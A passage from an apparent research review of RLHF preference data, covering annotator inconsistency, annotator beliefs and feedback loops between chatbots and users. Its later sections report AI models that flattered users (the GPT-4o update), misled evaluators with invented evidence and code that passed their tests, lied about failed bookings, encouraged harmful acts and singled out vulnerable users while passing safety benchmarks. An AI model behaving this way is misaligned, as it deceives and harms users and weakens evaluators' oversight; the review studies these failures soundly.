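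For the last group, they report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the total change in feature weights. This total adds up the changes between successive sessions, so it can only rise, and the correlation is not strong evidence of drift. The comparison with the other groups is better evidence, because this group's weights changed the most. But noisier answers produce noisier weights, so random answering could explain much of the difference.

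### The effect on reward models

The researchers then trained a small neural reward model for each participant on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate averaged 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on half of everyone's answers, pooled together. The difference between the same two groups was only five points, but this shared model made more errors than the individual models in all four groups.

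Noisy answers could explain the 16-point difference even if nobody's preferences changed. The researchers formed the groups from the same answers they used to train and test the models, so people who answer noisily end up in the unstable group and are also harder to predict. If 20% of a person's answers departed from her preferences, even a model that represented those preferences perfectly would get 20% of her answers wrong.

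But noise alone would not make a model less accurate over time. When the researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones, errors for the least stable group rose significantly over time in three of four cases, and the fourth narrowly missed significance. For models trained on the first session, the regression implies that errors rise by about 0.8 points each time the number of questions since training doubles, assuming it uses natural logarithms, or about four points between the 10th question and the 240th. Drift over these few days therefore probably explains only a small part of the 16-point difference.

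The five sessions took a little over eight days on average, so the study can't show how much people would change in a year. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five. Those who stayed may have been unusually careful or willing to click through the questions for the pay. The participants were members of the public deciding about imaginary patients, and doctors making real decisions might be more consistent.

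### Chatbot answers three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest with chatbot responses. Participants compared two responses to one of their own ChatGPT queries. A language model wrote both, but had access to personal information about the participant for only one. Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

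People preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (74%) where they had first called one response much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had first called it slightly better.

If people pick their favourite 80% of the time, two independent answers will agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The result therefore resembles the least consistent kidney scenarios. But ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, and the range is wider because each person judged several pairs. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some of the 24 changes may not have been reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a change.

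The researchers therefore trained and tested their reward model on only the 291 strong preferences, and it predicted 72.8% of them correctly. This is close to the 74% rate at which people repeated such choices, but a model could score higher than 74%. If two answers agree 74% of the time, each matches the person's usual choice about 85% of the time, so a model that always predicted the usual choice would also be right about 85% of the time.

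### Similar questions in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few preference datasets contain repeated questions, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for similar items that the same person had rated. People scored chatbot responses in PRISM and rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100 in PluriHarms. The researchers called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

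Many of these pairs were not repeats of the same question. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt and the same response. In PluriHarms, the researchers thought 392 of the 673 pairs deserved different ratings. For example, they expected a request for a graphic story about animal abuse to score higher than a request for a milder story. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs differed in the direction the researchers expected.

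Ratings can also change when comparisons would not. If a rater gives two answers 80 and 60 on Monday and 60 and 40 on Tuesday, both ratings fall by 20 points, but the rater prefers the first answer on both days. A reward model trained on the rater's comparisons would learn the same preference from either day.

The other three PluriHarms prompt pairs asked for the same thing in different words, yet 17% of the time an annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. The average rating fell from 80 to 65 between the two reactor prompts. For a pair of prompts about security research, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average changed by only one point because the increases and decreases cancelled out. Averaging removes changes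 that cancel out in this way, but not a shift in the overall rating like the one for the reactor prompts. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and an annotator might reasonably think one reactor request was more dangerous than the other.

The strictest test covers 44 PRISM cases in which the same person gave different ratings to the same response from the same model. The ratings differed by 35 points on average. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to mistakes such as not reading the response, and one to a real preference that hadn't yet settled.

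The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all annotations. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reasonable preference about the content. They couldn't imagine one for greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes.

### A 13-point gap in harm ratings

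Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable answers don't average out in a large dataset, as random ones mostly would. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers also report that removing the less consistent annotators flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

But "inconsistent" here describes how much an annotator's ratings vary across prompts on the same theme, and the measure involves no repeated questions. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, then divided the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings.

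Two annotators might rate many privacy and animal-abuse prompts, half of them mild and half severe. One judges by topic and gives every privacy prompt 30 and every animal-abuse prompt 90. Her ratio is 0, which marks her as very consistent. The other judges by severity and gives every mild prompt 30 and every severe one 90. His ratio is about 1, which the researchers associate with weak or absent preferences. Yet both might repeat their own ratings exactly a year later, so the 13-point gap could reflect different ways of judging harm rather than unreliable answers.

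The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five annotators. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Small panels are sensitive to who is on them. If 55% of all annotators consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict 41% of the time. A fair comparison would therefore use a random half of the annotators, which would also flip some close verdicts.

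The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered data. They say it remains an open question whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve one.

### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better noise model, such as a Bradley-Terry model with a separate reliability for each annotator, would not solve all of these problems, because different faults need different remedies. A developer should discard or downweight a non-attitude, but should reword a question if its wording determines the answer. They also argue that the inconsistency they found favours permissive harm ratings, which ordinary noise models don't handle well. The first argument is convincing, but the second is weaker because it relies on the theme-based measure.

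The researchers are concerned that random utility models don't distinguish people who weigh real considerations that vary with the context from people who have no preference or who respond to the order of the options. A defender of these models could say that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it is reasonable. The researchers often agree when the person is weighing real considerations.

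Non-attitudes, or answers from people who have no real preference, do limited harm in pairwise comparisons if they are unbiased. A person who answers by tossing a coin produces a reward gap of zero, which fairly represents her lack of preference. But if a developer pools her answers with other people's, they shrink the fitted gap, just as random label flips do.

The researchers argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the annotators' inconsistency, because people who pass attention checks are also inconsistent, and inconsistency varies with content and wording. The kidney study gives this some support, since it excluded sessions with failed checks. But passing those checks shows only minimal attention, because in each check one patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. Unreliable people are also difficult to identify in advance. Demographic, political and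 psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the theme-based measure.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across RLHF datasets or how much they affect trained systems. They also accept that human feedback may matter less as developers turn to rewards that a computer can verify, but point out that safety training and evaluation still depend on human judgement.

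Cost is a smaller obstacle. The researchers suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, which adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget in their example. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats, the estimated rate of self-agreement for someone who agrees with herself 80% of the time has a standard error of about nine percentage points. This is precise enough to identify people who answer at random, but not to rank ordinary annotators by reliability.

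### Telling noise from a change of mind

Repeated questions are more informative if researchers vary the time between them. Suppose an annotator gives her preferred answer 90% of the time and her preferences stay the same. Her two answers to the same question will conflict in 18% of cases, whether she gives them ten minutes or a week apart. If she instead changes her mind about one question in five between sessions, the conflict rate within a session is still 18%, but the rate across sessions rises to 31%. The difference between the two rates measures the change in her preferences. Memory can distort this comparison, because people may repeat a recent answer without reconsidering the question.

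The kidney study repeated scenarios both within and across sessions, so its data could be used to compare the two, but the published figures combine them.

It is much harder to tell whether a particular person has changed her mind than to estimate how common such changes are. Suppose she answers a scenario ten times, choosing A six times and then B four times. If the order of her answers were random, the chance of a clean switch in either direction would be about 1%. For someone with only six answers, four of one kind and two of the other, the chance is 13%. With hundreds of participants and six scenarios each, some clean switches will happen by luck.

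Even when a participant clearly switches to a new way of deciding, their choices don't show why. Someone who starts to decide by life expectancy alone may have concluded that it matters most, or may be tired of reading the other seven features. Keswani and colleagues consider this a basic limit of learning from choices and recommend asking people for their reasons.

Asking people for their reasons also has problems. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the most consistent answers used few features but rated more features as important, so their ratings matched their choices less well than those of inconsistent participants, though the difference between groups was only borderline significant. Researchers could also show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, but that answer may also depend on how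 the researcher asks.

Consistency checks miss differences in how annotators interpret the criteria when each annotator's interpretation is stable. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass every retest, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria and testing statistically whether different groups interpret the same item differently.

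### What annotators believe about the system

An annotator's answers can change even if her goals and her reliability stay the same. Someone who wants to arrive quickly and safely might prefer that a self-driving car overtake if she thinks it drives well, but hang back if she thinks it makes mistakes.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with videos from a driving simulator. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Before they started, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video.

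People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is more likely to have the stronger preference for caution, by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 per group after quality checks and balancing. They used only answers given with extreme confidence, so the result may not hold for less certain judgements.

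In the researchers' model, annotators judge an action by what they expect the system to do afterwards. Under simplifying assumptions, including noiseless preferences, the researchers prove that if an annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected total reward, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, this bound is ten times the original error.

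They also simulated an agent crossing a grid with a cliff. When the agent moved at random half the time, training on labels based on the assumption of perfect control gave an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels based on the correct amount of randomness. When the agent had perfect control, labels based on the correct assumption gave an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for labels based on the assumption that it moved at random half the time. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, labels based on the incorrect assumption of no randomness did best.

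As a system improves, annotators may therefore begin to prefer bolder behaviour while still wanting the same outcome. A retest would show that their answers had changed, and a reward model that doesn't account for their beliefs about the system would be fitted as if their values had changed. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about the system's known limitations, or showing them its recent behaviour before each round of comparisons. New comparisons would then suit the current system better, but older ones would still reflect what people believed about an earlier version.

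## What happens when systems learn from the users they affect

Annotators and users can change their answers after they see a system behave differently. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job to open a café. One possible answer points out that the rent exceeds her likely revenue, and another praises her courage. She gives the praise a thumbs-up. The developer collects many such reactions, and the next version praises people's plans more often. Users' reactions to that version then become the training data for the one after it.

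She may have given the thumbs-up because she wants an accurate verdict and mistook the praise for one. In that case, the system has exploited a preference error, and she would withdraw the thumbs-up if someone took her through the accounts. Or months of praise may have taught her to want praise, so that she chooses it even when she knows the plan is bad. The system has then influenced her, because her preference itself has changed. Flattery can also change her opinion of the plan while she still wants an accurate verdict.

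The developer sees the same thumbs-up whether the system exploited users' errors or influenced what they want. Researchers can detect exploited errors if they know the right answers. To detect influence, they have to compare people who used the system with similar people who didn't, and ask both groups what they want. Carroll and colleagues explain formally why training might favour influence, but not how often it happens.

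### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of this loop in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

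OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

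A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If user feedback has 30% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the candid answer by 2.7 at 30% and the odds of the flattering answer by 7.4 at 40%.

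Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had reacted well. It later said that launching was the wrong decision. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, the same kind of data used in the new reward signal. If users favour agreeable answers, a system that has learned to give them will pass such a test.

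OpenAI's account is good evidence of what the company changed, which tests it ran and when it withdrew the update, but weaker evidence of what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, made several changes at once, and reports no experiment that removed only the new signal. It also reports no measurements of users' views or preferences before and after the update, which was fully live for only a few days. The account therefore shows that users reacted favourably to a sycophantic system, but not that the system changed their views or preferences.

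In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that users come to regret, but not with flattery they come to want, because they would still rate it highly in the long term.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes errors harder to spot. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, LLaMA-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs.

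The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and gave them the full passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody in either group knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

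| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
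| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three settings. In the first, the evaluators did worse than chance. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained system's output (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become careless. The trained systems invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

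The evaluators were trying to find the right answer throughout, and their pay depended on it. The experiment therefore shows a system exploiting their errors of judgement without changing their preferences.

Later work has cast doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had truncated the passages. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. About a third of the programming prompts were also truncated.

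Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with Chatbot Arena votes. They supplied the full passages, switched to the newer model Llama 3.1 and let it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result.

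Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, and that Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the restriction. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. A system that is right 72% of the time could still be unusually persuasive when it is wrong, and nobody has measured this.

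The original study is still good evidence that people accept more errors from a system that has learned to sound right, but it is poor evidence of how often standard RLHF produces such a system. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They add that the known case in a commercial product came from the feedback of users rather than paid annotators.

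### Training on simulated users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated the whole feedback loop between a model and its users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to simulated users, who rated each conversation good or bad. The researchers then retrained the model on the ratings and repeated the process. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which works with single ratings and doesn't need pairs of responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users, but GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in one kind of conversation.

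The researchers built four kinds of conversation:

- Users seeking therapy-like support wanted approval for harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed out of their sight. The model learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, because users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings.
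- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already been through safety training. In another experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else.

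A system can get higher ratings by targeting vulnerable users even when there are few of them. Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users rate a harmful answer +1 and a safe one −1, while the other 98% do the reverse. A system that gives everyone the safe answer averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that gives everyone the harmful answer averages −0.96. A system that can tell the groups apart can give each the answer it rates highly and average 1. That is only 0.04 more than giving everyone the safe answer, so the average across all users would barely change when the system started to harm some of them.

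Ordinary safety tests didn't reveal the harmful behaviour either. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored the same as before on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training total, improved some benchmark scores but did little to stop the behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking instead.

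The therapy and political users already wanted approval, and the booking users couldn't see the error, so the model exploited existing weaknesses. Only the users who were unsure about a harmful act came close to being changed by the model, because its advice led them to an experience that raised their later ratings. But the researchers wrote that reaction into the simulation, and they call the set-up unrealistic. The experiments show what training can find if some users react in these ways, but not how many real users do.

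Paid annotators are harder to manipulate than users. A system usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, but a user's messages can reveal which tricks will work on her.

### Flattery in a single conversation

Experiments with real people can measure whether flattery changes their views as well as their ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed interpersonal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and reported a 13% higher likelihood of using it again for similar questions.

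The flattery also made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict, according to a summary of the same research by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They also cite an experiment by Rathje and others in which a conversation with sycophantic AI led people to more extreme political views. These changes of opinion followed a single conversation and don't show that people's underlying goals had changed. They still present developers with an awkward problem, because users give the higher rating to the system that distorts their judgement.

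*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) mostly provides evidence about ratings. Participants talked with AI personas that ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic. On average, they rated the objective persona 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. The odds that people became less confident in their opinions were also about five times as high with the objective persona as with an ordinary baseline model.

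Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions. This figure combines all four personas, so it doesn't measure the effect of flattery. People also change their answers when nobody has tried to persuade them, as they did when retested on kidney decisions and chatbot comparisons.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic adviser

Lasting changes in preference take longer to observe. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited about 1,400 American adults and randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about possibly unwise personal choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where approval could do harm.

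Each week, participants said how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They generally preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The standardised effect was 0.19, which means a random person from the sycophantic group has about a 55% chance of leaning further towards the chatbot than one from the neutral group.

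Ibrahim and colleagues interpret this as a change in where people want to get advice. But the weekly question was about the participant's own chatbot, not chatbots in general. If people like a sycophantic chatbot more, they will say they are more inclined to consult it, even if their tastes haven't changed. The gap appeared early and persisted, which fits both explanations equally well.

The effect on satisfaction with other people is harder to explain as a rating of the product. The sycophantic group rated their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. This would be a change in what people want from a conversation, but the study measured satisfaction, not the standard.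 An additional experiment tested another explanation, that sycophantic AI makes users blame the people they discuss, and found no increase in blame after one conversation.

The sycophantic group did not differ significantly from the neutral group in intellectual humility or in how well they felt other people understood them.

### When experience changes the choice

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people before and after a conversation whether they would rather talk to an AI or a person. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Both the AI and human listeners had instructions to be supportive, so the experiment tested exposure to AI support rather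 than flattery.

Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. This change in stated preference occurred both among people who had first chosen AI and among those who had first chosen a human.

Most of the change happened in the group that talked to a human, though. The paper's group sizes imply that before the conversation, 68% of the people later assigned to the AI group had chosen the AI, as had 62% of those in the human group. After the conversation, that share was only about two points higher in the AI group and about 17 points lower in the human group.

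Learning from experience could explain much of this. People rated the AI as more supportive after talking to it, and they found human listeners less judgemental than they had expected. They resemble the tea drinker who tries both teas and changes her order because she knows more. A system that ignored that change would serve her worse.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Participants' preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This result makes it less likely that the shift fades as soon as a conversation ends. The study doesn't show whether these people had found out what suits them or lost the habit of turning to others.

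### What people say they want and what they choose

Recommender systems, which select posts and videos for a feed, learn mostly from engagement, but users may say they want something other than what they engage with. Suppose someone tells a video site that she wants fewer angry political clips, but she picks one over a cooking video on 70% of evenings. A reward model fitted to her clicks would score the angry clip 0.85 higher, while her survey answers would rank the cooking video first.

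Either answer could be wrong. She may click out of temptation, like the woman at the donut shop, or she may tell the survey what she thinks a sensible person would say. The feed can also go against her stated preference for years without changing it. To find out whether the feed has changed what she wants, researchers would have to ask her the survey question repeatedly and compare her answers with those of people who saw a different feed.

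Much of the research on feeds asks whether they create echo chambers that make users' opinions more extreme. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) reports that some randomised trials, observational studies and simulations have found such effects, others have found the opposite, and systematic reviews have reached no firm conclusion. These studies concern opinions, so even a clear result would not settle whether engagement matches what users say they want.

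There is a similar gap between what people say they value in chatbots and what they choose. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what kinds of support mattered to them, they valued emotional support much more from people close to them than from AI. For practical information, the source made no significant difference. Another 500 people then tried three unlabelled chatbots and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one over the neutral and challenging versions. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

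The choice shows that developers who train on which chatbot people continue with will reward something people say they want mainly from each other. It doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves, because the two groups contained different people, or that anyone's preferences had changed, because each trial lasted only three turns.

### The lock-in hypothesis

The loop could also affect a whole population. Qiu and colleagues propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with apparent authority, and then learn them again from users who have become more confident in them. Over time, opinions would become less diverse, and a false belief may become permanent. In reward lock-in, by contrast, a system preserves one person's preferences because it serves an old estimate of them.

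In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which learns only from the people. Everyone treats what they hear as independent evidence. If the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁ and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, the group settles on a false value whenever

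(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

The reason is double counting. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left-hand side is 4. Each time a piece of evidence passes from the people to the AI and back, its influence quadruples, so after five round trips it counts 1,024 times as much as a new measurement. Chance errors in the first few measurements then outweigh everything people learn later. With both weights at 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.25, so the influence of old evidence shrinks with each round trip and the group finds the true value.

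The result depends on people never realising the AI is repeating their own views, and on the AI having no other source of information. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and independent AI capabilities work against lock-in. People may also give less weight to an adviser who speaks for a large group, which would lower λ₂ as N grows.

The researchers then had 100 copies of a small language model hold opinions on topics such as population decline and consult an AI authority that could see all their opinions. Over repeated rounds, the copies converged on similar and often extreme views. The copies only simulate people, and they may trust an authority more readily than real people do.

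For evidence from actual use, the researchers analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT on a separate website. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, especially concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these value-laden concepts fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

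Qiu and colleagues also checked whether the trend in diversity turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could test, though results on other measures were mixed for the last GPT-3.5 switch. They then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who was writing. All six measures pointed towards lower diversity after a switch, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

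Diversity of concepts is an indirect measure of belief. People may write about fewer subjects because they have found tasks the chatbot does well, without changing their opinions. A new version can also differ from the old one in ability and style, so a shift in diversity when the version changes may not come only from training on newer human data. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They recommend randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users.
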